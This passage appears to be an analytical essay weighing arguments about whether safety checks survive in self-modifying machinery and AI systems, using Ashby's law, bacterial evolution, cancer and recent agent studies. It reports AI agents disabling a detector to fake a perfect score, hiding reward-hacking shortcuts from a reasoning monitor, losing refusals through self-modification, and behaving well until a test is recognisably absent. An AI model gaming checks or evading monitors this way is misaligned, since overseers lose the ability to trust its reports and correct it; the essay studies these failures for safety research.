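Most of those interactions don't occur in practice, though. If each of a thousand robots affects only the ten nearest to it, 5,000 pairs interact, and doubling the number of robots only doubles that number. Effects that reach every robot usually travel through something they share, such as the air, the power supply or the network. When a thousand robots release solvent into one building, all 499,500 pairs interact through the air, but a few measurements of the air are enough to monitor these interactions.

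A few responses can sometimes handle a very large number of combinations. Ashby describes a heated water bath that three kinds of event might disturb: a draught, sunshine or a cold object. Over a year, 400 such events could form 3⁴⁰⁰ different sequences, a number with 191 digits. A bath with three responses can handle all of them because it deals with each event as it comes.

This works only if the remedies for separate problems also work when the problems occur together. A worker can safely mop up spilt bleach or spilt ammonia, but the two react to form a poisonous gas when mixed, and knowing how to clean up each one isn't enough to predict that. A warehouse that stocks a hundred cleaning fluids has 4,950 pairs to consider. Such interactions are the strongest support for Ellen's argument, because inspecting each part separately would miss them.

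### Which disturbances count

The packing robot fails only because its parcels have a front. A plain rectangular box looks the same after a turn of 180 degrees, so forwards and backwards count as one outcome. Four turns are then enough for all eight arrivals. Ashby extends the law to cover this case. If each response turns *k* different disturbances into the same outcome, at least *r*/(*kc*) outcomes remain. For the plain boxes, this minimum is 8/(2 × 4) = 1.

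So the law concerns only the differences that affect the outcome somebody wants to protect. If the temperature of a particular chip makes no difference to people, a controller that protects people can ignore it. Disturbances that share a remedy count as one. Suppose a thousand kinds of software fault can all be fixed by restarting a robot from an approved copy. The controller then needs only to detect that there is a fault and restart the robot, without identifying which kind it is.

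Designers can also reduce the variety before the controller has to deal with it. If the warehouse limits itself to 20 cleaning fluids, the 4,950 pairs become 190. If it divides its thousand robots among 50 separate rooms, so that each can affect only the other 19 in its room, the 499,500 pairs become 9,500. However, standardised parts share their faults, as the voting experiments showed, and separated robots can't help one another.

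Ashby anticipated much of this disagreement. He thought large systems were usually hard to control because of the variety of the disturbances, and that people were wrong to blame size. Larger systems tend to have more variety because every part that is in an uncertain state or open to the outside adds some. But the first estimate of that variety is often too high, since disturbances may turn out to be related or to repeat. Discovering such a constraint can make an apparently impossible task possible.

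Where no such constraint exists, there is an absolute limit to how much a controller of fixed capacity can regulate, however cleverly its owner rearranges it. An ecologist in that position might deal with outbreaks of a disease and leave its slower spread alone. Ashby even suggested that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". If so, the quantity of control is a poor guide to its consequences. A controller that can't regulate everything may still be able to regulate the things that kill people, if it can identify them.

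### What an open environment puts back

One objection is that limiting disturbances in this way works only in controlled settings. A warehouse manager can limit the cleaning fluids on the shelves, but nobody can standardise rivers, soils and human bodies. Ellen's point about the limits of sensors and models applies most strongly to these uncontrolled settings. A machine that keeps learning also keeps producing new kinds of disturbance, so any table of disturbances and responses goes out of date.

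Chlorofluorocarbons are a real example. Chemists introduced them as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. For more than 40 years, no safety engineer's table would have had a row for the danger they posed to the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists warned that they would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Once people understood the danger, a single response, phasing out production, dealt with millions of refrigerators and spray cans, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The open environment did restore variety, but the damage was slow enough for people to notice and stop it.

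Ellen has a better argument about what today's controls depend on. A critic pointed out that semiconductor factories are highly automated, yet errors don't accumulate until they kill everyone inside, because people and machines notice and correct them. Ellen replied that such factories also need people. If a plant harms too many of its workers, others refuse to work there, and the same goes for the people who supply its power, parts and raw materials. These choices keep factories tolerable for humans without anyone having to list the hazards. Machinery that could run the whole supply chain itself would escape this pressure, leaving only its built-in controls.

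In terms of Ashby's law, the human economy supplies an enormous variety of responses that no engineer had to design, and full automation would remove them. Anyone who cites the safety record of existing industry as evidence about self-sustaining machinery has to allow for that loss. But pressure from the labour market is much weaker against slow harm. People went on working with asbestos for decades, until doctors counted the deaths and governments restricted its use. Deliberate monitoring reduced a harm that the labour market hadn't, so losing the labour market doesn't show that monitoring must fail.

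### The hashiness model

Whether a controller falls behind as machinery spreads depends on how fast the need for control grows. If ten times as many parts create ten times as many dangers, ten times as many monitors can keep up, but not if the dangers grow roughly a hundredfold, as the number of pairs of parts does. Sandberg's "hashiness" model is an attempt to study this growth mathematically. It represents the AI and the system that aligns it as functions, which vary in hashiness (how thoroughly they mix their inputs) and *circuit complexity* (the smallest number of logic gates that can compute them).

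Two simple rules show why mixing matters. Suppose a machine has 20 switches, each on or off at random, and a controller can see only 19 of them. If the machine does harm when more than 15 switches are on, the hidden switch matters only when exactly 15 of the others are on, which happens about 0.7% of the time. If the machine instead does harm when an odd number of switches are on, the hidden switch always matters, and the controller can do no better than guess.

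The second rule is fairly simple. It can be computed with 19 gates, whereas most possible rules for 20 switches need tens of thousands, so a rule can be hashy without being complex. A controller that could see all 20 switches could easily handle the second rule, because flipping any one of them would prevent the harm. Mixing is dangerous mainly when combined with something the controller can't measure or calculate.

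Mixing can also vastly increase the work that control takes. Suppose a controller has to keep 40 yes-or-no conditions at their safe values. If each condition has its own control, this takes at most 40 adjustments, and a 41st condition adds one more. If actions affect the conditions as unpredictably as a hash function would, the controller can only try one action after another. Each action has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of making all 40 conditions safe, so the controller would need about a trillion tries on average, and a 41st condition would double that. It would also have to make them in simulation, since real ones could be fatal. Such exponential growth would give step five the difference in kind that Petillo alleges.

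How closely the real world resembles either case is an open question. Cryptographers have to work hard to make functions mix so thoroughly, and many physical dangers don't behave that way. More waste heat, for example, means more warming. But the effects of a new chemical on the human body are much harder to predict from its formula. Ellen wants the model to address what share of the machinery's possible outputs would kill people, how finely the lethal outputs are mixed with the harmless ones, and whether a control system simpler than the whole machine could tell them apart.

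A critic of the proposal expected the result to resemble the good regulator theorem or Rice's theorem, and to be only slightly relevant to AI because its premises would be too strong. Ellen answered that both theorems show real limits to control, and that the model would use conservative assumptions about how hashy the AI is and how hard it is to hit the range of conditions that people can survive. This plan is reasonable, but a conservative assumption about how hard that range is to hit needs evidence from biology and engineering, which mathematics can't supply.

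The project originally planned to prove a theorem, but *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, a collection of summaries from a volunteer research programme, later describes the work as "a first, exploratory step". The team wants to identify which quantities matter and learn whether the resources needed for control grow in proportion to them, grow exponentially, or jump abruptly at some threshold. These are the right questions, but the team doesn't appear to have published any answers.

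Proving that control is impossible in a very hashy world would make the rest of Ellen's argument harder to defend. Cumulative selection needs small changes to have mostly small effects, so that a variant can keep what already works while it improves. In a very hashy world, a harmful routine could still spread through exact copying, but it couldn't adapt step by step, just as nobody can forge a hash one bit at a time. Substrate-needs convergence therefore requires variants' effects on machinery to be orderly enough for selection to work, while their effects on people are too disorderly for a controller to track. Both could be true, since chips and bodies are sensitive to different things, but proponents would have to show each separately.

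## When selection acts on the checks themselves

So far the checks have mostly stayed the same while everything around them changed. But in a self-modifying machine, damage, learning or redesign can also change the parts that correct errors and monitor the system, and selection can then make the changed versions more common.

Suppose each warehouse robot runs a self-test that takes up 2% of its working time. Every night the central computer copies each robot's software in proportion to how much work that robot did. If the self-test prevents breakdowns that would reduce a robot's output by more than 2%, the robots that run it get more done, and the test spreads. If it only prevents injuries to people, the robots that run it get 2% less done, so the ratio of robots with the test to robots without it falls by 2% a night. Starting at 99 to 1, the ratio reaches 1 to 99 after about 455 nights,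 or 15 months.

The operator could refuse to copy any robot that lacks the test. Selection would then favour robots with a shortened or ineffective test, unless the operator detected and rejected those as well.

Ellen expects checks that protect people to be lost, like the second kind of self-test. An animal's immune system persists because it helps the animal survive, but a protection that engineers add for people outside the machinery may make the machinery less likely to survive. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* adds that a change in the machinery's goals might make it more robust, in which case the machinery would help spread the change, much as a body supports useful microbes.

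### Bacteria that lost their DNA repair

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. They have since gone through more than 73,000 generations on the same sparse diet. The original strain had working enzymes that correct errors in its DNA. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) describes how strains with defective repair, called *mutators*, took over six of the twelve populations. *Adapting the engine to the fuel* reports that these defects typically raise the mutation rate 50 to 100 times.

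The broken repair probably didn't help the bacteria in itself. But mutators produce more mutations of every kind, including the rare helpful ones. If one cell in 10,000 is a mutator with 100 times the normal mutation rate, about 1% of the helpful mutations that take over the population will have arisen in mutators. When one does, the broken repair gene takes over with it, because these bacteria don't exchange genes. If the share of mutators stays the same, the chance that this has happened at least once reaches 63% after 100 takeovers.

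Mutators also collect more harmful mutations, but these take longer to build up. *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* explains that a mutator can take over before most of that harm occurs. Low mutation rates should eventually return once the pressure to adapt eases, if a mutation that can restore them is available.

The mutation rate later fell in three of the six populations. In one of them, a repair gene originally had a sequence of six DNA letters repeated three times. By generation 2,250, a copying slip had added a fourth repeat, which disabled the repair. The opposite slip later removed the extra repeat, and the restored gene had taken over by generation 42,250, nearly two decades into the experiment. The mutation rate returned to roughly its original level. This reversal was unusually easy because copying slips often add or remove a repeat, but they cannot restore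 a gene that has lost a long stretch of DNA.

Some damage doesn't show up in the environment where selection takes place. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* found that mutators lost much of their ability to live on foods that the laboratory didn't provide. Strong selection can also raise the mutation rate further. In an antibiotic experiment described in *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, bacteria that started with one disabled repair gene repeatedly evolved even higher mutation rates.

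Engineers can avoid much of this. The bacteria lost their DNA repair because successful cells passed on broken repair genes along with everything else. If the warehouse copies a robot's entire software, a broken self-test can spread in the same way with an excellent gripping routine. Copying only the gripping routine would prevent this. The warehouse can also reinstall the self-test from a reference copy, whereas the bacteria could regain repair only through a chance mutation. However, DNA repair corrects storage errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about checks on functional errors, where there may be no correct version to reinstall.

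### Cancer, large animals and two levels of selection

Cancer develops through selection among cells in a body that constantly monitors itself. A cell that divides when it shouldn't leaves more descendants than its neighbours unless something stops it. One of the most important safeguards is p53, a protein that responds to damaged DNA by halting cell division or making the cell kill itself. Selection inside a tumour favours cells that have lost this check, and about half of human tumours have a mutation in *TP53*, the gene for p53.

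In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that large animals get far less cancer than would be expected, an observation that became known as *Peto's paradox*. A person weighs about as much as 2,800 mice and lives some 30 times as long. If every cell had the same chance per year of starting a tumour, a person would develop more than 80,000 times as many tumours over a lifetime as a mouse. But the two species have broadly similar risks, so human cells must be much better protected.

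Elephants seem to owe part of their protection against cancer to extra checks. In 2015, cancer researcher Joshua Schiffman and colleagues reported that elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, where humans have one (counting the versions from both parents as a single copy). After exposure to radiation, about 15% of elephant blood cells self-destructed, compared with 7% of human blood cells. The team estimated that around 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11–25% of people. Most of the extra copies are incomplete, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

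Recent studies disagree about whether large animals have fully compensated for the added cancer risk that comes with their size. In 2022, Orsolya Vincze and colleagues studied records of 110,148 zoo mammals from 191 species and found that the risk of dying from cancer was largely independent of body mass and life expectancy. Two studies in 2025 found more cancer in larger species. Zachary Compton and colleagues analysed 16,049 post-mortem examinations of 292 species, including birds, reptiles and amphibians, and found that tumours became more common with body weight, although for malignant tumours the pattern appeared only after they adjusted for gestation length. George Butler and colleagues found the same trend across 263 species, but bird and mammal lineages that had evolved large bodies quickly had less cancer than their size predicted.

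These studies measured different things, since an animal can have a tumour and die of something else, but none found a cancer risk close to proportional to the number of cells. So evolution has greatly strengthened the checks in large animals, even if it hasn't cancelled the whole effect of size.

Within one body, selection favours cells that escape these checks, but across many bodies it favours animals whose checks work, because animals that die young of cancer leave fewer offspring. Selection between bodies needs a population of separate bodies, many of which die. A single machine system spread across the world would have no such population, so its makers would have to strengthen the checks deliberately before it grew.

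Almost every animal also begins as a single cell, so it inherits very few of the variants that built up in its parents' bodies. (Tasmanian devils are an exception, because they have a cancer that spreads between animals through bites.) A machine that kept repairing itself for centuries would lack this protection unless somebody periodically rebuilt it from a checked copy.

Cancer therefore does not support the idea that selection inside a system must defeat its checks, at least over a normal lifetime. But an elephant's checks against cancer protect the elephant and not the trees it eats. In the same way, the checks inside self-sustaining machinery would do nothing to protect the humans living alongside it.

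### Organisms that evolved around a test

A check can keep working as designed and still become useless if selection favours variants it doesn't catch. Joel Lehman and colleagues described an example in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of researchers' stories about evolution in computers.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. In one experiment, he wanted to prevent them from evolving faster copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to copy more slowly in the test than in the main population. Ofria then made the test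 environment more like the main one, but some fast copiers still evolved that passed the test.

Thompson's compiler needed a skilled designer, but nobody designed this behaviour, and the organisms had no goals. The test selected for the behaviour by deleting the fast copiers it caught and leaving the ones it missed. Unlike a hash check, the test allowed partial success, so a mutant that did slightly better had a slightly better chance of surviving, and improvements could accumulate.

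This is one researcher's experience with very simple programs, so we can't tell from it how often the problem occurs or how long it takes to appear in larger systems. Ofria discovered it because he was also measuring copying rates in the main population, and the system didn't use those measurements to decide which organisms to delete. A warehouse could take a similar precaution by keeping some of its measurements out of every decision about which software to copy. Selection would then have no direct way to favour routines that only look good on those measurements.

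### An agent that edits its own code

AI researchers have begun to run similar experiments on language-model agents. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used practical tests in place of the proofs that a Gödel machine requires. They started with one coding agent, which consisted of ordinary software around a language model with fixed parameters. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examined records of its own performance, proposed an improvement and edited its own code.

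Each new version first attempted ten programming tasks. If it still worked, it attempted 50 more, and the best versions attempted 200 in total. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix faults in real software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. Agents did worse when their improvements didn't carry over to the process that modified them, and when each new version was always built on the latest one.

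The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, which recorded where each version came from. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in the main experiment.

In a second experiment, the language model sometimes wrote that it had used a software tool when it hadn't, and the researchers scored each version on how well it prevented this, with a maximum of 2. One version reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, but it had disabled the detection and left the fault in place, despite instructions to leave that part of the code alone. The researchers had also hidden the scoring program from the agents, which made such results less common but didn't prevent them.

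The agent couldn't change the scoring program, but that program relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. A protected safety program in the warehouse would have the same weakness if it counted collisions from a log that the robots could edit. A separate camera would be harder for their software to affect. The experiment shows that this can happen within a few modifications when a language model proposes the changes, so it need not take a long series of random mutations. It doesn't show that such versions always win, since the researchers noticed this one and could examine what had changed.

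Some other systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while working on a task, which leaves little time to test a change before its first use.

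### How agents lose the habit of refusing

Many language models have another kind of check, a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether this tendency and other safe behaviour survive when agents update their parameters, memory, tools or workflow. They called changes that go wrong without an attacker *misevolution*.

Safety scores fell in every tested model that had trained on data it generated itself. The table gives results for other kinds of change and the effect of adding an instruction, such as a reminder to treat memories as references, not rules.

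| What the agent changed | Measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past programming work | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow for programming tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of past dealings with customers and patients | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and combined them, but the last step tended to prefer more detailed answers, which could be more harmful if the request was harmful. This is true selection, because a search program tried many workflows and kept the one with the best programming score, which did not depend on refusing any requests.

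The memory results fit less well because memories accumulated without competing to be copied. In the third row, the researchers also wrote the memories themselves, to see whether agents would repeat actions that had earned good ratings but were wrong for the new case. A simulated run with a customer-service agent showed how this can start. The agent behaved well for 50 rounds, so an operator who checked it only at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and by round 60 was giving refunds far too readily.

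Shao and colleagues also tested tool reuse, giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could create a tool. In the second, reusing that tool might be dangerous. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, with rates for individual models ranging from 56% to 76%. The study had no comparison group of agents that solved the second task from scratch, so we can't tell how much of the danger came from reuse.

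In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of memory more carefully. They let seven models collect memories from harmless tasks only, then gave the models harmful ones. All seven became more likely to carry out harmful tasks on all three sets of tests. For example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate on one set rose from 17% to 23%.

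With memories of harmless tasks, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks, up from 37%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the longer prompts did not explain the increase. The researchers attribute it to the memories describing how to get things done and containing no examples of declining. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. No model returned to its original level of safety on its own, and in runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

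Robots that learn overnight from successful deliveries could develop the same bias, because they would not learn from deliveries they were right to abandon. Neither study is evidence that the loss is irreversible. The underlying models' parameters never changed in the memory experiments, so deleting the memories would restore the original behaviour, but it would also erase the experience gained.

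*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) compared agents that modified themselves with otherwise identical agents that didn't. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records. The self-modifying agents changed their instructions, memory or tools while doing ordinary tasks, then made no further changes during the safety tests. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

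The agents that had modified themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their unchanged partners failed none, but this exaggerates the difference because the researchers had searched for tasks that only the modified agent failed. Across all the candidate tasks the search produced, the modified agents failed 32% of attempts (1,105 of 3,435) and the unchanged ones 24% (833). These candidates also came from a search for failures, so neither figure is an estimate for everyday use. Self-modification did improve performance on the final test tasks, of which the modified agents completed 47% and the unchanged ones 36%.

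### Does the loss have to build up?

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of such findings, argues that small losses add up because "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". In its example, a system loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation. After 50 generations it has lost about 40%, although no single step was large enough to raise an alarm.

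The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out correction. Suppose that in every generation somebody compares the system with the original and restores half of whatever it has lost. The total loss then settles at about 1%. Comparing with the original matters because each generation differs from the previous one by only 1%, which a test could easily miss, while after ten generations without correction the difference from the original is nearly 10%. An operator who compares each version only with its predecessor could approve all 50 steps.

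A stronger claim comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*. They argue that a society of AI agents can't keep modifying itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe. By isolated they mean that once the process has begun, no new information about human standards of safety reaches the agents. If *I*ₜ is the amount of information that the system's state at round *t* contains about those standards, in bits, then

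*I*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *I*ₜ.

This follows from the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. The information can't increase, but it could stay the same for ever. An isolated warehouse that stored an untouched copy of its original model would lose none of this information, because the copy would be part of its state.

To show that safety declines, and not just that it can't increase, Wang and colleagues add an assumption about training. Each round, the agents learn from a limited sample of their own output, and behaviour missing from the sample, along with anything similar, tends to become rarer. Suppose a safe response makes up one in 1,000 outputs, and each round uses 1,000 outputs. Then 37% of rounds contain no example of it. The assumption is plausible for models that train on their own text with no reference copy, but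 it need not hold for every isolated system. Wang and colleagues describe safety as "always vanishing" in the paper's subtitle, but their formal result describes the "typical outcome".

The experiments ran for 20 rounds with agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small model. With one method of self-training, the average harmfulness of responses to 50 dangerous requests, which included text designed to get past the model's refusals, rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The agents also became less truthful. They were already unsafe at the start, so the experiment shows unsafe agents getting worse. Wang and colleagues also discuss posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but people set up and instruct those agents, so the site is a poor example of isolation.

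Their proposed remedies are ordinary forms of correction. An outside checker would filter the data before each round of training, and the system would regularly compare itself with the original model and return to an earlier version if it had drifted too far. They haven't tested these remedies, but by proposing them they concede that the theorem doesn't apply to a system with outside correction. The theorem applies more directly to Ellen's machinery, which has no people to supply that correction, though it could still keep a reference copy.

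### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. Das and colleagues built such a monitor for one of their models. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs from agents that had changed their instructions or memory, but only 55% from those that had changed their tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in a tool.

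A monitor of this kind works only while the reasoning reflects what the model does. Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model describes a training run that weakened this connection. The model sometimes earned a good score without properly doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The penalty for reward hacking accidentally depended on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

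Over the course of training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. Anyone who counted mentions would have concluded that the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions *rose* by 26%. At the start, 11.2% of the shortcuts went unmentioned in the reasoning, and by the end 36.4% did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, then, there were roughly 126 at the end, and the number taken silently went from about 11 to about 46. (This is approximate, because Google inferred the shortcuts from features of the solutions.)

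In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. It was a small run and not part of any model Google released, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training adjusts parameters to improve a score, as selection does by keeping the variants that score well. Here, either fewer shortcuts or fewer mentions of them could improve the score, and training mostly reduced the mentions. If Google had judged the run only by the mentions, it would have missed the damage to the monitor. A separate measurement revealed the problem, as it did with Ofria's organisms.

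### Natural selection or breeding

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will shape AI whatever individual developers intend. AI systems vary, new versions inherit much from old ones, and some versions spread more than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold. Companies and armies will adopt the systems that give them an advantage, and will hand over more decisions to those systems to keep up with rivals. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfish behaviour, such as deceiving people, gaining power and resisting replacement. He proposes countering this by carefully designing AI's motives, limiting what AI can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

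The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that meeting those minimal conditions doesn't make AI evolve like a wild animal. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and it becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. They argue that AI is more like a domestic animal, because people knowingly choose which systems to copy and generally prefer obedient and harmless ones. Even ruthless competition between companies needn't produce selfish machines if customers don't want them.

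Breeding for docility works. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes in Siberia, selecting only for tameness. By the twentieth generation, about 35% of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which sought human contact. But breeders get what they select for, which may differ from what they want. Choosing the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared cage can favour hens that injure their cage-mates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead bred from whole cages that did well, and yearly deaths fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations.

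The computer experiments support both sides in part. In all of them people chose what to reward, as Boudry and Friederich describe, and nothing in the results required a drive to survive or gain power. Yet directed selection weakened or bypassed checks, because the researchers rewarded a score that differed from what they cared about. Hendrycks's worry about deception therefore doesn't depend on AI evolving by natural selection. But breeders, unlike natural selection, can notice such a result, go back to an earlier version and change what they reward.

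Boudry and Friederich agree that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that it reproduced and competed without human supervision. The self-sustaining machinery Ellen describes would do exactly that, so their reply doesn't answer the argument for substrate-needs convergence. On their view, though, the decisive step is the change from supervised to unsupervised reproduction, which people could refuse to take.

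If they did take it, the checks would have to last without a breeder. The cancer evidence suggests that they would last better if losing them hurt whatever was being copied. In the warehouse, the factory could refuse spare parts to any robot that failed an outside safety inspection, so that protecting people affected the robot's own survival. But a factory that skipped the inspections would save time and build more robots, so the same selection pressure would then act on the factory. The system would need some part that selection couldn't change.

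## Giving up adaptability to gain stability

Engineers can protect a check from selection by letting less of the system change. They can freeze the part that does the checking, regularly return the learning parts to an earlier state, and adopt new designs only as fast as they can examine them. The system then learns more slowly or stops learning. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* works out this idea in detail, because learning could shift the goals of the long-lived institution it describes, however well error-correcting codes preserve the record of those goals.

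### One gripper through every check

Suppose the warehouse's grippers drop too many wet parcels, and its operator asks an AI engineer to design a better one. After weeks of work on speed and grip, the engineer's goals might shift so that it cares less about people's safety. Or its goals might stay the same, but the soft pads it designs might shed a fine dust as they wear, which damages people's lungs over several years.

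Forethought uses research and engineering as an example. The institution starts with an AI it trusts and experiments to find the smallest change that gives the AI the missing skill, in this case knowledge of wet cardboard. It tests the changed AI thoroughly before letting it work.

When the job is done, the operator resets the engineer to its tested state. Suppose the engineer's goals have a 0.1% chance of shifting on any day. Without resets, the chance that they have shifted is 31% after a year and 97% after ten years. With a reset every 30 days, it never exceeds 3% and averages about 1.5%. Weekly resets would lower the chance further, but they would erase what the engineer had learned about wet cardboard before it finished the design. The gripper design survives a reset, and so do any notes the engineer left for its successor, which could pass on any shifted goals.

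The operator could also give the job to three engineers and take a majority vote. If each has a 1.5% chance of having shifted, independently of the others, the chance that at least two have shifted is about 1 in 1,500. But three engineers will produce three different grippers, so they have to vote on narrower questions, such as whether a given pad is safe. And if all three learned from a handbook that doesn't mention dust, they will all approve the pad.

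The supervisors are copies of the engineer that spend much less time on the subject and have to approve every insight and design. They have learned less, so their goals have had less opportunity to shift. They only need to stop disastrous decisions, such as designing a gripper that can close on a hand, not judge whether each decision is the best one. But their ignorance is also a weakness, because a supervisor that knows little about the pads may not check what happens when they wear out.

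The operator also keeps testing the engineer, for example by simulating a backlog of parcels with a person standing in the way. Forethought points out that testers at least as capable as the engineer can find and remove clues that would reveal the test. However, they can't simulate everything. A year of experience is hard to fake, and some inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. An engineer with bad intentions could behave well until it saw such an input. Forethought suggests supervising the engineer more closely whenever one appears, or using tools that read its internal calculations, if those tools become good enough.

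These layers all check the engineer, and none tests the air for dust. To find the dust, somebody has to run the pads until they wear and measure what comes off, or notice that the staff are getting ill. Forethought expects AI systems that share the institution's goals to make accidental mistakes, and expects the institution to adapt when it notices them. That is reasonable for harm that people can detect and reverse, but it means the scheme mainly protects against shifting goals. Ellen's argument is about the physical effects of machinery and doesn't require any AI's goals to change.

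The most extreme option is to keep the old gripper. Forethought says that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could halt technological progress, and even philosophy, so that it never faced a question its original goals couldn't settle. Keeping the old gripper would avoid the new pads and their dust, but the factory would drop more parcels. Some change would still happen, because the old grippers would wear out, and if their rubber supplier ran out of a raw material, the factory would have to use a substitute.

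### What a safeguard costs against a rival

Ellen argues that rigid designs would lose to flexible ones. Programs that can change and branch into different versions become better at using resources and multiplying, so a single group that released such a design could overrun everyone who had kept theirs fixed. Even a perfectly safe design would be one step from disaster, because a faction in search of an advantage could alter it. (Ellen's own note adds a question in brackets about whether the alteration would really give an advantage.)

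Ellen was answering an argument Shulman published in 2012. Shulman imagined two civilisations spreading through space with self-copying probes. One only wants to expand, while the other wants to fill the places it reaches with happy lives. The second can expand just as single-mindedly and create happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Until then, its only extra burden is carrying the instruction to create those lives later. A probe might need exabytes of data anyway (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), so the instruction might add a billionth to its storage and slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the second civilisation would fall a hundredth of a light year behind.

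Such small handicaps would matter if expansion could continue for ever, but it can't, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. Growth on Earth is also limited. Machinery that started at one tonne would weigh as much as the planet after about 72 doublings. If a careful design and a careless one started with equal mass and the careful one doubled 1% more slowly, it would still end up with about 38% of the total.

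In a 2021 forum discussion, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used Shulman's argument to answer the worry that competition would force everyone to reinvest everything and leave nothing for people. Christiano thought that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. He considered war and a lawless race for space more likely to cause harm, and wanted people to discuss treaties that could prevent them. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. But he feared that a ruthless subculture could grow inside one of the competing powers so gradually that no leader would call a meeting to stop it.

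Shulman's civilisation can postpone happiness until the race is over, but people on Earth need a habitable planet throughout. Protecting them therefore includes keeping the Earth habitable, which limits how the machinery can use it. The resulting loss is tiny for machinery spread through the solar system, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, but it could be large for machinery still confined to the Earth.

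Competition also continues after the available space is full, because parts wear out and have to be replaced. Suppose a safeguard slows the copying of a design, and one copy in a million lacks it. If nobody removes the copies without the safeguard, they grow to half the population in the times shown below.

| What the safeguard costs | Rounds of copying | At one round a day | At one round a year |
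|---|---|---|---|
| One part in a billion | 14 billion | 38 million years | 14 billion years |
| One part in a million | 14 million | 38,000 years | 14 million years |
| 1% | 1,400 | 4 years | 1,400 years |
| 50% | 20 | 20 days | 20 years |

Storing an instruction belongs near the top of the table, and employing three engineers and a supervisor to do one engineer's work belongs at the bottom. So although Shulman co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, his argument that keeping values takes few resources doesn't show that the paper's checks do too. The paper's argument doesn't depend on efficient checks, because it assumes that the institution already dominates the world's economy and armed forces. The institution can therefore use very inefficient methods and prevent anyone else from using AI without such checks.

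Even an institution with no outside rivals has to remove internal routines that skip the checks, because they have the same advantage as an outsider. It has to remove them faster than they spread, so safeguards that reduce output only slightly need much less policing. If a safeguard reduces a design's output by 1%, removing 2% of the unsafeguarded copies in each round is enough to make them dwindle. If it halves output, the unsafeguarded copies double relative to the others in every round, and the institution has to remove more than half of them each time.

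### Can a small instruction steer a large system?

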